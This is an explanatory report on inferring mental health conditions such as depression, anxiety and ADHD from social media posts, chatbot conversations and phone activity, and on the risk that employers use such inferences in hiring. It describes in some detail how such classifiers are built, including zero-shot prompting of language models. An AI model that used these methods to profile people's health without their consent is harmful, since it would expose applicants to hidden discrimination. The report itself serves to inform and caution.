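# Inferring mental health conditions from platform data, and the risk that the inferences are sold or used in hiring

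## What a mental health inference is and how it could reach an employer

A mental health inference is a label or score that marks a person as having, or being likely to develop, a mental health condition, and that is based on data other than medical records. Here that data is platform behavioural data, meaning records of what people write, view, search for and do on websites, apps, phones and AI chatbots. For more than a decade, researchers have built software that makes these inferences, mostly hoping to find people with untreated depression. An employer could use the same scores to choose between job applicants.

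Suppose an applicant for an office job has been depressed since the spring and has told nobody, not even her doctor. Her posts have become lonelier and more focused on herself. She has asked a chatbot why she can no longer concentrate, and her phone's activity log shows that she is awake at 3 a.m. most nights. No record links her name to depression, but software could infer it from these traces. If the result reached the company she has applied to, its recruiters would believe something about her health that she never told them.

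The applicant is invented, but many people are in her position. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, SAMHSA (2026), found that 20.6% of American adults had a mental illness in 2025 and that only 50.9% of those adults received mental health treatment that year. Some of the untreated adults will have an older diagnosis on file, so the untreated share overstates how many have no record. Among people who felt they needed treatment and went without, 72.9% thought they should have been able to cope on their own, and 61.4% thought it would cost too much. An inference could be the first time anyone has labeled a person in this group with a mental health condition.

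### Diagnosed, disclosed, inferred, predicted

An employer's belief that an applicant has a mental illness can have four quite different bases, which are easy to confuse.

A diagnosis in a medical record is a clinician's conclusion after an examination. For attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), *ADHD in Adults* (2026), a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a symptom checklist, a history going back before age 12, a check for other causes, and sometimes questions to friends and family. A disclosed condition is one that a person has chosen to reveal, and that person decides when and whom to tell. For instance, someone might tell an employer in order to get help limiting distractions at work.

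An inference about a current mental health condition is a statistical guess made without examining the person. She may not know that the guess exists or think of herself as ill. A prediction of a future condition may concern someone who is well today, which makes it especially hard to contest. An applicant whom software wrongly labels as depressed could in principle produce a psychiatrist's letter, but no letter can show that she will stay well next year. In the US, at least, the law also protects her less against a prediction than against a mistaken belief that she is already ill.

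*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) opens with an employer who receives a score classifying an applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version, the score comes from a wearable device that records neural signals. In the other, it comes from the applicant's writing and earlier posts. The versions are otherwise identical, and the applicant faces the same problem in both, which is that the employer holds a claim about her mind. Horiuchi calls that claim an attribution and warns that the broader term "mental data" would make weak science seem like fact.

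Horiuchi would regulate a score as a mental-state attribution if the vendor's customers treat it as evidence of psychological disposition, even if the vendor sells it as "risk" or "engagement." An "emotional stability" score is a proxy, meaning that it correlates with a diagnosis but is not one. An employer can act on a proxy without ever seeing a medical term.

### Depression, anxiety disorders and adult ADHD

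Depression is more persistent than ordinary low spirits. The World Health Organization's *Depression* describes episodes of low mood or lost interest that last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, sometimes with disturbed sleep, tiredness and poor concentration. In the US, 7.4% of adults (19.7 million people) had a major depressive episode in the past year, according to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026). The share was 14.2% among people aged 18 to 25, when many apply for their first jobs.

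Anxiety disorders involve fear and worry that are intense, excessive and hard to control, typically for at least several months. They include panic disorder, social anxiety disorder, specific phobias and generalised anxiety disorder, in which the worry ranges over everyday matters. WHO's *Anxiety disorders* (2025) reports that 359 million people, or 4.4% of the world's population, had an anxiety disorder in 2021, more than had any other mental disorder. The American survey measured symptoms instead of disorders. SAMHSA reported that 6.6% of adults, and 12.2% of those aged 18 to 25, had moderate or severe anxiety symptoms in the previous two weeks.

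ADHD begins in childhood, though many people learn they have it much later. Adults with ADHD may struggle to manage their attention, finish long tasks or stay organised, and their childhood hyperactivity may remain only as restlessness. Staley, Robinson and colleagues estimated in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* (2024) that 6.0% of US adults, about 15.5 million people, had a current diagnosis in late 2023. Of these adults, 55.9% had been diagnosed in adulthood and 36.5% were getting no treatment. The estimate is based on self-reports from members of two commercial survey panels and leaves out adults with undiagnosed ADHD.

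The symptoms of depression, anxiety and ADHD overlap a good deal. The official descriptions of all three include trouble with concentration or attention, and the CDC adds that sleep problems can cause symptoms like those of ADHD. The applicant's bad nights and her question to the chatbot would be consistent with any of the three conditions, or with caring for a new baby.

### What the accuracy figures mean

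To train or test a model, researchers need an independent measure of who is depressed. They often use the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the usual cut-off for possible depression. A model trained on PHQ-9 totals learns to predict a person's questionnaire score, which can differ from a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

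The share of a group that has a condition is its base rate, and for depression that figure depends heavily on who measures it and how. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over reached the PHQ-9 cut-off in 2021–2023. SAMHSA's figure is lower, at 7.4%, even though it covers a whole year, because it leaves out teenagers and counts only major depressive episodes. In England, *Common mental health conditions*, part of the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, used a structured clinical interview and found depression in 3.8% of adults. Anyone evaluating a product that "detects depression" should ask which of these definitions its makers used.

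Developers often report a model's performance as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks people. To label anyone, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software flags a person. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. With a lower threshold, the software flags more of the people who have the condition and more of those who don't.

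An applicant's lawyer will want a different number: the share of flagged people who have the condition. This is the positive predictive value, and it moves with the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In a pool of 1,000 adult job applicants that matches the national rate, 74 would have had a major depressive episode in the past year. A model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% each (invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic) would flag 59 of them, along with 185 of the other 926 applicants. So 59 of the 244 flagged applicants would have the condition, a positive predictive value of about 24%. About three in four flags would be wrong, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the model as 80% accurate. If all the applicants were aged 18 to 25, with a base rate of 14.2%, the positive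 predictive value would rise to about 40%.

Whether an error rate like that is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a clinic offers them a conversation, it can correct its mistakes there, whereas a recruiter who quietly drops flagged applicants never learns which flags were wrong.

### The steps between data and harm

Four steps lie between the applicant's late-night scrolling and a rejection letter: collection, inference, transfer and use. Different people control them.

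Social networks, app makers, website trackers and chatbot companies collect records of people's behaviour, usually for reasons unrelated to health. Inference happens when someone runs a model on those records. A university group or the platform itself may do this, and an advertising company or a vendor of hiring software could do it too.

Transfer occurs when the inference is passed to someone the person never dealt with. Data brokers collect and sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. They trade in segments, which are named lists of people grouped by a known or inferred trait and sold mainly for advertising. Another possible channel is social-media screening, in which an employer, or a firm it hires, checks an applicant's online activity. US law may treat the firm's findings as a consumer report, which is a report on a person that a reporting agency provides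 for decisions such as hiring. Consumer reports carry duties of notice and accuracy. Use occurs when the information affects who gets the job, whether through a recruiter, a hiring manager or a ranking program.

Horiuchi makes a similar division, with legal duties that increase at each stage. Anyone who designs the elicitation or processes the inputs has some duties. They have more if they generate, keep or pass on an attribution about a person, and more again if they act on it. The division also helps in weighing evidence. Proof that a model works in a laboratory is only weak evidence that anyone sells its output, and advertisers buying a broker's list does not show that employers use it in hiring. The studies Horiuchi cites show that smartphone data and Facebook posts carry some information about depression and personality, but none of them tested what a gatekeeper does with that information.

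The steps can also be combined. An employer's own software could take in data about applicants and rank them, with no separate label and no sale.

### Where the worry came from

The researchers who built the early models wanted to help people. A group that included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research found that changes in new mothers' activity and language on Facebook predicted postpartum depression, which is otherwise detected largely through what mothers report. *AI-Enabled Depression Prediction Using Social Media* (2021), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Johannes Eichstaedt, also addresses the need for better detection, noting that between 13% and 49% of Americans with depression get treatment. Eichstaedt proposed screening whole populations, with their consent, through the language of their Facebook posts, with roughly the accuracy of standard questionnaires. He also warned that this kind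 of analysis can turn quasi-public posts into protected health information, and that regulators must treat it as such. His proposal depends heavily on consent, which is the part most likely to be dropped when an employer runs the model.

Horvitz set out the legal side of the danger in *Data, privacy, and the greater good* (2015), a *Science* article written with Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. The article describes "category-jumping" inferences, in which a system uses data from far outside medicine to draw a conclusion about someone's health, possibly one that the person has deliberately kept from others. American privacy rules protect health information according to its type and the setting it comes from, so they don't cover a public tweet, even when a model can infer a risk of postpartum depression from it.

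They also observed that privacy law, by limiting who knows about an illness, had limited who could discriminate because of it. An inference removes both protections. They argued that disability law still offered some protection, since an employer who rejects someone over an inferred impairment breaks the law even if the inference is wrong, but that it did not cover a mere predisposition. They wanted controls on how organisations use data, in addition to the existing controls on collection, and rights for individuals to see and correct the information others hold about them.

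Samaritans Radar, a suicide-prevention app from a British charity, involved no employer. It scanned tweets for signs of a mental health crisis and alerted the writer's followers so that they could step in. Critics did not doubt the charity's purpose, but they feared that the alerts would steer bullies and stalkers towards vulnerable people. A petition against the app drew 1,200 signatures, and the app closed after the outcry raised concern among regulators.

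Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and former programmer, applied the question to hiring in her 2016 TED talk, *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*. A friend of hers had built a system that estimated the likelihood of depression from social media data months before any symptoms, and hoped doctors would use it to intervene early. Tufekci also described hiring software that learns from data on past employees and looks for people who resemble the high performers. At a conference for human resources managers, she asked an executive of a very large company whether its system might be weeding out people with a high future likelihood of depression without the executive knowing.

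Tufekci argued that the usual checks would miss a hiring system that screened out people at higher risk of depression. The gender balance of the hires might look fine, and nobody would find a variable labelled "higher risk of depression" in the software, because the model would have inferred the risk from other data. The executive replied, "I don't want to hear another word about this," and walked away. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for unlawful disadvantage to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended it. Tufekci granted that such a system might be less biased than human managers in some ways, and that it could make financial sense.

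Her scenario is hard to cover under a scheme like Horiuchi's, which applies only when somebody presents or treats an output as evidence about a person's mind. The scheme would probably not cover a ranking that merely happens to correlate with depression.

The argument has two premises that need support. The first is that depression affects the performance data from which the software learns. This is plausible because Brody and Hughes found that 87.9% of people above the PHQ-9 cut-off reported at least some difficulty with work, home or social activities because of their symptoms, although the question did not separate work from the rest. The second is that the software has data on applicants that contains similar signs of depression. The model built by Tufekci's friend learned from social media with depression as its target, whereas a hiring system that has only CVs and test answers has much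 less information from which to infer it. Tufekci presented her scenario as a question, and in the talk she named no employer whose system had done this.

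## What can be inferred from the things people write

Models like the one Tufekci's friend built learn from social media posts. Some newer ones use conversations with chatbots, which can reveal much more. The meaning of any model's score depends on whose writing the researchers collected and how they decided who had the condition.

### How a text model works

A text model learns from people about whom researchers already know two things: what they wrote and whether they had the condition.

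*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) used up to five years of Facebook posts from hospital patients who had agreed to share them, and excluded anyone who had written fewer than 500 words in total. Such studies exclude people who rarely post, so the accuracy figures do not cover them.

The researchers then label each person using a medical record, a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, or the person's own public statement about a diagnosis. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, reviewed 92 studies and found other methods too, including having clinicians or language models rate the posts. Self-declared labels are easy to gather in bulk, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, caution that they record something a person did on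 social media, which may not match a clinician's diagnosis. A model trained on any of these labels also learns to reproduce their errors.

Next, software turns each person's words into numbers, which researchers call features. The simplest feature is how often someone uses a given word or two-word phrase. Another counts words from a ready-made list, such as a list of sad words. Software can also group words that tend to occur together, so that "hospital", "pain" and "surgery" form one topic. A person's score on a topic depends on how often she uses each word and how strongly that word belongs to the topic, added up over all words:

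p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

Merchant and colleagues reduced each patient's posts to 700 numbers: 200 topic scores and the frequencies of 500 words and phrases.

Fitting the model means finding how much weight each feature deserves. In logistic regression, a common method, the estimated probability that a person has the condition is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

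where each x is a feature, each w is its weight and b is a constant. If the depressed people in the sample use "I" more than the others do, that word will tend to get a positive weight, and heavy use of it will push the estimate up. With hundreds of features and only a few hundred people, the procedure can also pick up coincidences, so researchers usually penalise large weights.

The last step is to test the model on people whose data was not used to fit it. Many studies use ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers split the sample into ten groups, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat for each group. An auditor should check that they split the sample by person. If one person's posts fall on both sides of the split, the model can do well by picking up that person's habits. Even a correct split tests the model only on people similar to those it was fitted on, so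 a good result among hospital patients is limited evidence that it would work on job applicants.

### Depression on Twitter and Facebook

*Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013) was one of the first studies of this kind, and came from Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research. The researchers paid online workers 90 cents each to fill in depression questionnaires and asked for access to their public Twitter accounts. Of the 1,583 who took part, 637 agreed to give access. The researchers dropped careless answers and people whose depression had begun outside a set period, which left 476 users and about 2.2 million tweets. On the main questionnaire, 171 of these users scored in the high range. For those 171, the researchers used only tweets from the year before the date the users gave for the start of their depression.

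The depressed group posted 38% less than the others, replied to people 32% less, and used first-person pronouns 68% more. They were most active late in the evening. Using 188 such measures, the model classified users with about 70% accuracy, a modest gain over the 64% it would have achieved by calling everyone "not depressed". The model found 63% of the depressed users, and 74% of the people it flagged were in the depressed group, which made up more than a third of the sample.

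The Twitter study relied on people's own memory of when they became ill. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used hospital records instead. Over 26 months, researchers approached 11,224 patients in an urban emergency department. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their social media data and medical records, and 1,175 of them were able to log in to Facebook. In that group, 176 had a code for depression in their records, and 114 of those had written at least 500 words before the code first appeared. The researchers matched each of the 114 with five patients who had no recorded depression, and cut off all six patients' posts at the same date. They dropped one patient with too little text, which left 683.

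The model reached an AUC of 0.69 using the language of these earlier posts. Adding other information helped little. Age, sex and race alone gave an AUC of 0.57, the length and frequency of posts gave 0.59, and the time of posting gave 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The timing of the posts also affected accuracy. Among the 307 patients with enough text in every period, posts from the last six months before the first record of depression gave an AUC of 0.72, while posts from three to nine months before gave 0.62. Eichstaedt and colleagues note that doctors often record depression late, so some of these patients were probably already ill when they wrote the posts. The study is therefore better evidence that software can infer undiagnosed depression than that it can predict depression in someone who is well.

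The researchers also found that the model agreed with medical records about as well as screening questionnaires did. The questionnaire figures came from a separate study of 1,551 elderly adults. Questionnaires and records often disagree about who is depressed, so matching the questionnaires' level of agreement is a fairly low standard.

Patients who later had a depression code wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often. They wrote more about tears, missing someone and being alone, and they used more hostile words, such as "hate" and "ugh". Talk of hospitals, pain and surgery was among the strongest signs. Each sign is weak by itself, and the model gets its accuracy by combining many of them. Eichstaedt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.13 between depression and first-person pronouns, so heavy use of "I" is almost no evidence that a particular person is depressed.

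Some signals of depression differ between platforms. The depressed Twitter users posted less than their peers, whereas the Facebook patients who later had a depression code in their medical records wrote more, by a median of 1,424 words a year. Late-night posting helped distinguish depressed users on Twitter but was nearly useless for this on Facebook. Self-focus and negative emotion were signals in both studies. A vendor that has tested a model on only one platform therefore has little basis for claims about how it performs on another, especially if the model relies on posting habits.

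Merchant and colleagues extended the question to 21 kinds of medical condition in 999 patients. They drew on the same hospital and the same pool of 949,530 Facebook posts as Eichstaedt and colleagues, so their results are not an independent confirmation. Facebook language predicted all 21 conditions better than chance. The AUC was 0.64 for depression, 0.66 for anxiety and 0.58 for psychoses, compared with 0.74 for diabetes and 0.79 for pregnancy. Body-mass index, an ordinary medical measurement, predicted diabetes in the same patients with an AUC of 0.64, the same as Facebook language achieved for depression.

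More severe illness may be detectable earlier. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* used Facebook data from people whose psychiatric diagnoses clinicians had confirmed. Its models could identify those with schizophrenia-spectrum and mood disorders from activity more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation.

### Anxiety and ADHD

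There is less evidence on anxiety than on depression, at least in studies that checked against medical records. Merchant and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.66 for anxiety, based on 122 patients with recorded anxiety.

*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports a much higher figure, an AUC of 0.95 across 286,994 Reddit posts. No author appeared in both the training and the test data. The first three posts from each user were almost as informative as the full history. However, the model's task was to recognise posts that express anxiety, and 71.9% of the anxiety posts contained a term for the disorder, 104 times the rate in the comparison posts. The researchers reply that the model did not need those terms, because it did nearly as well with measures of self-reference alone.

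That reply doesn't establish how well the model would work on posts about other topics. Ma and colleagues describe earlier work by Ireland and Iserman, who found that the same Reddit users wrote differently in anxiety-support forums and in neutral ones. Members of the anxiety forums also wrote differently from other users in neutral forums, so part of the signal remains when they post elsewhere. A model would probably detect an anxious applicant from her posts about football less reliably than an AUC of 0.95 suggests.

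The best-known study of ADHD and social media posts is by Sharath Chandra Guntuku and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. It compared public tweets from 1,399 adults who said they had an ADHD diagnosis with those of matched controls, according to Ramsay's *Language of ADHD in Adults on Social Media*. The ADHD group was more likely to post between midnight and 6 a.m. Their tweets also tended to combine words like "hate" or "disappointed" with messages about failure or lack of focus, according to Penn Current's *Tweets reveal emotions, behavior patterns of people who suffer from ADHD*. Guntuku told Healthcare Analytics News that the study's model was right 76% of the time. The article added that the model would raise many more false alarms in the general population, where a smaller share of people have ADHD.

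Much more data is now available. In *ADHD-Lang*, Wiechmann, Kerz and colleagues (2026) released posts from 12,070 Reddit users who had disclosed an ADHD diagnosis and from the same number of controls, along with baseline results for three families of models. The labels are again self-declared.

ADHD and depression share some symptoms, and the overlap also appears in people's posts. Like the users with ADHD, the depressed Twitter users posted more late at night and expressed more negative emotion, so an ADHD model and a depression model could both flag the same person.

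Someone who has kept a condition private may worry most about whether signs of it appear in her posts before she discloses it. Ma and colleagues studied 89,605 posts by 739 Reddit users with eight conditions, removed each user's disclosure post and arranged the others by when they were written relative to it. For six conditions, including depression, anxiety and ADHD, the language of distress in the year before disclosure peaked in the final month. For five of the eight, the theme that grew most over that year was the search for a clinical explanation. The researchers chose users who eventually disclosed, and people who never would may write more guardedly. Ma and colleagues treat the language as a property of the posts and do not use it to classify anyone.

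### Models that need little or no training

The models above all needed a labelled sample first, which took months of recruitment or a large collection of self-declared diagnoses. Large language models have mostly removed that obstacle because they have already learned from vast amounts of general text. A user can ask one in plain words to rate a message for signs of depression. Researchers call this zero-shot use if the request contains no examples and few-shot use if it contains a handful. One request tested in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025) gave the model a one-sentence definition of generalised anxiety disorder, a passage rated zero, a passage rated three, and the text to rate.

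In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) measured how much worse language models perform without training for the task. They asked nine freely available models to mark which of eight emotions, such as hopelessness and worthlessness, were present in Reddit posts that human annotators had already labeled. The best of the nine scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The best model trained for the task scored 0.80. Gulino and Petrucci then ran their model, still without this training, over 469,692 posts from mental health forums on their own affordable hardware.

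Their test concerned emotions in single posts, and a hopeless post is not enough for a diagnosis. Even so, an organisation that wants a depression score no longer needs a dataset, a specialist team or an outside supplier. The absence of a purpose-built depression model in a company's software therefore gives an auditor little reassurance, because a general-purpose model that already summarises applicants' writing could produce the same inference on request. The organisation still needs people whose condition is already known to find out how often the score is wrong, but it can easily skip that step.

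### A week of conversation with a mental health chatbot

The most accurate result so far from people's everyday writing comes from Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that draws on methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate users' PHQ-9 depression scores from their first week of conversation alone. All seven researchers work for Slingshot and hold equity in it, and neither the data nor the code is public.

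The study covered 3,953 users who had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least 10 messages in the first week. The median was 80 messages. The researchers used 3,111 users for training, 420 for adjusting the model and 422 for the final test. They started with Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model, and replaced the part that produces words with one that produces a single number, the estimated PHQ-9 total.

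People who seek out a mental health chatbot are mostly unwell, and 81.8% of the sample scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. With so few low scores, the model would tend to overestimate. The team therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate scores for users who had skipped the questionnaire, and added 521 whom it rated low to the training set. Another 1,892 users, scored by the team's own model, brought the set to 5,524. The final version averaged the estimates of two models.

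On the 422 held-back users, the estimates correlated with the real scores at r = 0.67 and differed from them by about 4 points on average. The AUC was 0.88 at the usual cut-off of 10 and stayed above 0.80 at every cut-off the team tried, from 3 to 24. The elaborate extra labelling added little, since a plain version trained only on the 3,111 real questionnaires had a correlation of 0.64 and an AUC of 0.87. Another company with a similar store of conversations and questionnaires could therefore probably get close to these results.

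The model is much better at ranking people than at ruling out depression. At the cut-off, it had a sensitivity of 92% but a specificity of only 64%, so it flagged about a third of the users who scored below 10. It placed only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the minimal range. Of the users it flagged, 91% were flagged correctly, but flagging everybody would have been correct 80% of the time. The share of correct flags would be far lower among job applicants, most of whom are not depressed.

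Some of the error may come from the questionnaires. The team used a language model to check 750 transcripts and found that 10.1% directly contradicted the user's questionnaire score. For instance, a user might report no trouble sleeping on the form and then describe bad nights to Ash.

### Why help-seeking chat reveals more than ordinary posts

Tieleman and colleagues compare their result with earlier attempts to estimate symptoms from other kinds of text. The table shows some of their figures.

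| Text | People | Correlation with symptom score (r) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram posts | 749 | – | 0.63 |
| Text messages | 120 | 0.29 | – |
| Facebook posts | 120 | 0.36 | – |
| Facebook posts (figure for white participants) | 868 | 0.39 | – |
| Psychotherapy transcripts | 124 | 0.45 | – |
| Clinicians' notes | 48,594 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Conversations with Ash | 3,953 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Estimates from the Ash conversations account for about 45% of the variation in people's scores, and estimates from the Facebook posts for roughly 13% to 15%. These percentages come from squaring the correlations. The Facebook figures are typical. *Head versus heart* found a correlation of 0.31 between depression scores and estimates from Facebook language, only slightly better than the 0.25 for estimates from age and gender.

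The most likely reason for the gap is the difference in what people write about. Tieleman and colleagues point out that posts often contain few explicit mentions of symptoms, so a model has to rely on indirect signs such as pronouns. People talking to Ash describe their mood, their sleep and how they are coping, at length and in the first person, and the PHQ-9 covers the same subjects. The model is therefore largely converting a description of symptoms into a number, which is much easier than detecting an illness the writer has not mentioned.

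Subject matter cannot be the whole explanation, though, because psychotherapy patients also talk about their symptoms, and predictions from the transcripts in the table worked only moderately well. The transcript study was small and used a simpler method. Tieleman and colleagues warn that the populations, questionnaires and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

One concern is that the model may also be drawing on the chatbot's side of the conversation, since its input included Ash's replies, which respond to what the user has said. Tieleman and colleagues cite work by Burdisso and others showing that many models trained on a standard set of clinical interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions, not the patients' answers. Ash follows no fixed script, but a reply that offers comfort for a bad week could give the model a similar clue.

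### What ordinary chatbot logs reveal

Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one, and their histories are mainly about other things. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) examined the donated histories of 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada. A quarter of them scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. Of the 187,093 conversations, 6,639 (3.5%) concerned mental health, so the Ash model might not be as accurate on a ChatGPT account. But people had an average of 244 conversations each, and 3.5% of that is still about nine conversations on mental health.

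Even one such conversation can reveal a lot about a person. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) created 240 artificial conversations to avoid exposing real people. They took profiles from a national health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat with a general-purpose chatbot. They told the model playing the person to treat personal details as private. A separate model then tried to infer 21 facts about the person from the conversation. It could recover 33% to 41% of each profile, and when it gave an answer, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and 45% exposed all six. Long conversations did not expose more than short ones, and the most distressed people were not the most exposed.

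The weakness of this study is that a language model may not hold back as a wary person would. Wang and colleagues compared their conversations with real counselling transcripts and found a similar overall amount of disclosure. But counselling clients have chosen to talk to a professional, so the match is weaker evidence of how much someone would disclose when typing a single worried question between work tasks.

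Companies and researchers who share chat logs usually remove names and other identifiers first. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much this protects users. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users had stated details such as their age, gender, religion or family role. They then asked an openly available model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5% of a history.

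The study inferred demographic traits and did not test for any illness. It does show that much can still be inferred about people after their statements about themselves are deleted, and there is no obvious reason why health should be an exception. But the model relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical topics as a sign of a male user, and it classified half of the women as men. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. People who do not fit the model's assumptions may avoid having their real traits exposed but be falsely labeled.

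### The case for detection, and its conditions

Eichstaedt and colleagues note that primary care doctors often overlook depression, partly because a visit may last only 15 minutes and symptoms change over time. A model that could detect depression from people's posts could identify those who need a proper assessment some months earlier. Its speed and low cost make it attractive for screening, and would also make it attractive to employers.

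People also stop filling in questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues cite an analysis of eight digital health studies with more than 100,000 participants, half of whom dropped out within 5.5 days. They also cite research in which more depressed participants tended to leave earlier, which made treatment look more successful than it was. An estimate based on conversations people already have would cover some of those who leave, and could alert a clinician when someone gets worse. Tieleman and colleagues concede that their model is not ready for such alerts. A change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 is generally considered meaningful, and the model's average error is nearly that large.

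The researchers attach conditions to these uses. De Choudhury and colleagues took data only from people who opted in, and imagined software that would warn users themselves and point them towards help. Eichstaedt and colleagues also required consent, and saw the model as a first step before a questionnaire or a clinician's assessment. They wanted clear rules on who may see the data and why, and warned that people may change what they write if they think someone is analysing it. Merchant and colleagues wanted people to understand what they were agreeing to and to be able to withdraw their data.

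When Eichstaedt and colleagues asked emergency patients directly, only about one in four agreed to share their posts and records. By contrast, an ethics board found the Ash study exempt under a category of US research rules that covers the reuse of existing data without fresh consent. Interest in such models extends beyond medicine. Merchant and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that companies had already tested using risk profiles from social media to price car insurance.

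## What can be inferred from browsing, searching and phone use

Most phone and browser data records activity rather than writing. A log that shows an applicant awake at 3 a.m. may list only which apps she opened, when, and for how long. Researchers call the use of such records to describe a person's behaviour digital phenotyping. The review *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression* distinguishes active collection, in which people answer questions, from passive collection, in which the device records them without any effort from them. Passive collection matters more for hiring because it doesn't require asking the applicant anything.

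Records of browsing, searching and phone use usually give weaker evidence of depression than a person's writing does. But a few entries, such as a reminder to take a named drug, come close to stating a condition. Anyone can understand such a reminder without the statistical model needed to interpret late-night activity.

### How activity becomes numbers

*Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (Wang, Marchese and colleagues, 2026), the largest study covered here, used short log entries that gave the app or web domain, the time of the visit and its length. The researchers' software started a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity and sorted 3,691 domains and 1,001 apps by type, putting Google's search page and its email service in different categories. From this they calculated the time a person spent on each type of site, the number and length of sessions,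 the share of activity between midnight and 6 a.m., and how regular the daily pattern was.

Some features are estimates of things the log doesn't record. TikTok gives users a history of the past 180 days that lists each video's address and when they opened it, but not how long they watched. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) therefore treated the gap before the next video as viewing time. This method would also count time when the person had put the phone down.

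Inferring sleep and movement takes more guesswork. In *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024) treated the longest stretch without phone use each night as sleep, the last use at night as bedtime, and the first use in the morning as waking. To measure movement, they grouped nearby location readings taken while the phone was nearly still, and counted a place if the person spent at least 15 minutes there that day. They defined "home" as wherever someone spent the most time between midnight and 8 a.m., which for a nurse on night shifts would be the hospital.

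Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health*, derived 92 features from phone data, including step counts, background noise and how often the user charged the battery. What an app can collect depends on the phone, and theirs could record app use, noise and ambient light only on Android. In *Identifying Digital Markers of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD) in a Remote Monitoring Setting*, 26 of the 40 participants had to give up their iPhones for ten weeks because the researchers needed Android's sensors. An auditor should ask which phones a vendor tested, since a model that relies on Android data may have little usable data on an iPhone.

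Network traffic can also reveal a person's routines without an app on their phone. *CareNet* (Nef and Rodrigues, 2025) describes a system designed to estimate sleep timing and other habits from the times and destinations of traffic through a home router, but not its content. Nef and Rodrigues intend it for families and clinicians and call its indicators non-diagnostic. In a shared household, the system must first identify who produced the traffic.

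### Depression and web use among German adults

Wang and colleagues followed 1,146 adults in Germany for six months. The participants came from a commercial survey panel and agreed to have their web and app use logged. The researchers had phone data for 782 of them and computer data for 636, with 272 people in both groups. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 once a month, and the researchers compared each score with activity in the two weeks it covers.

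One analysis compared people whose PHQ-9 scores averaged 10 or more over the six months with people who averaged 5 or less. The table gives each group's averages.

| Measure | Phone, 10 or more | Phone, 5 or less | Computer, 10 or more | Computer, 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activity from midnight to 6 a.m. | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average session (minutes) | 55 | 42 | 76 | 74 |
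| Social media (minutes a day) | 34 | 25 | 21 | 16 |
| Messaging (minutes a day) | 22 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Entertainment (minutes a day) | 22 | 13 | 24 | 20 |
| News (minutes a day) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Shopping (minutes a day) | 3 | 4 | 12 | 10 |

On phones, the group with more symptoms was more active at night, had longer sessions and spent more time on entertainment. These three differences remained in a second statistical test that is less sensitive to a few very heavy users, but the differences in social media and messaging did not, so they are less certain.

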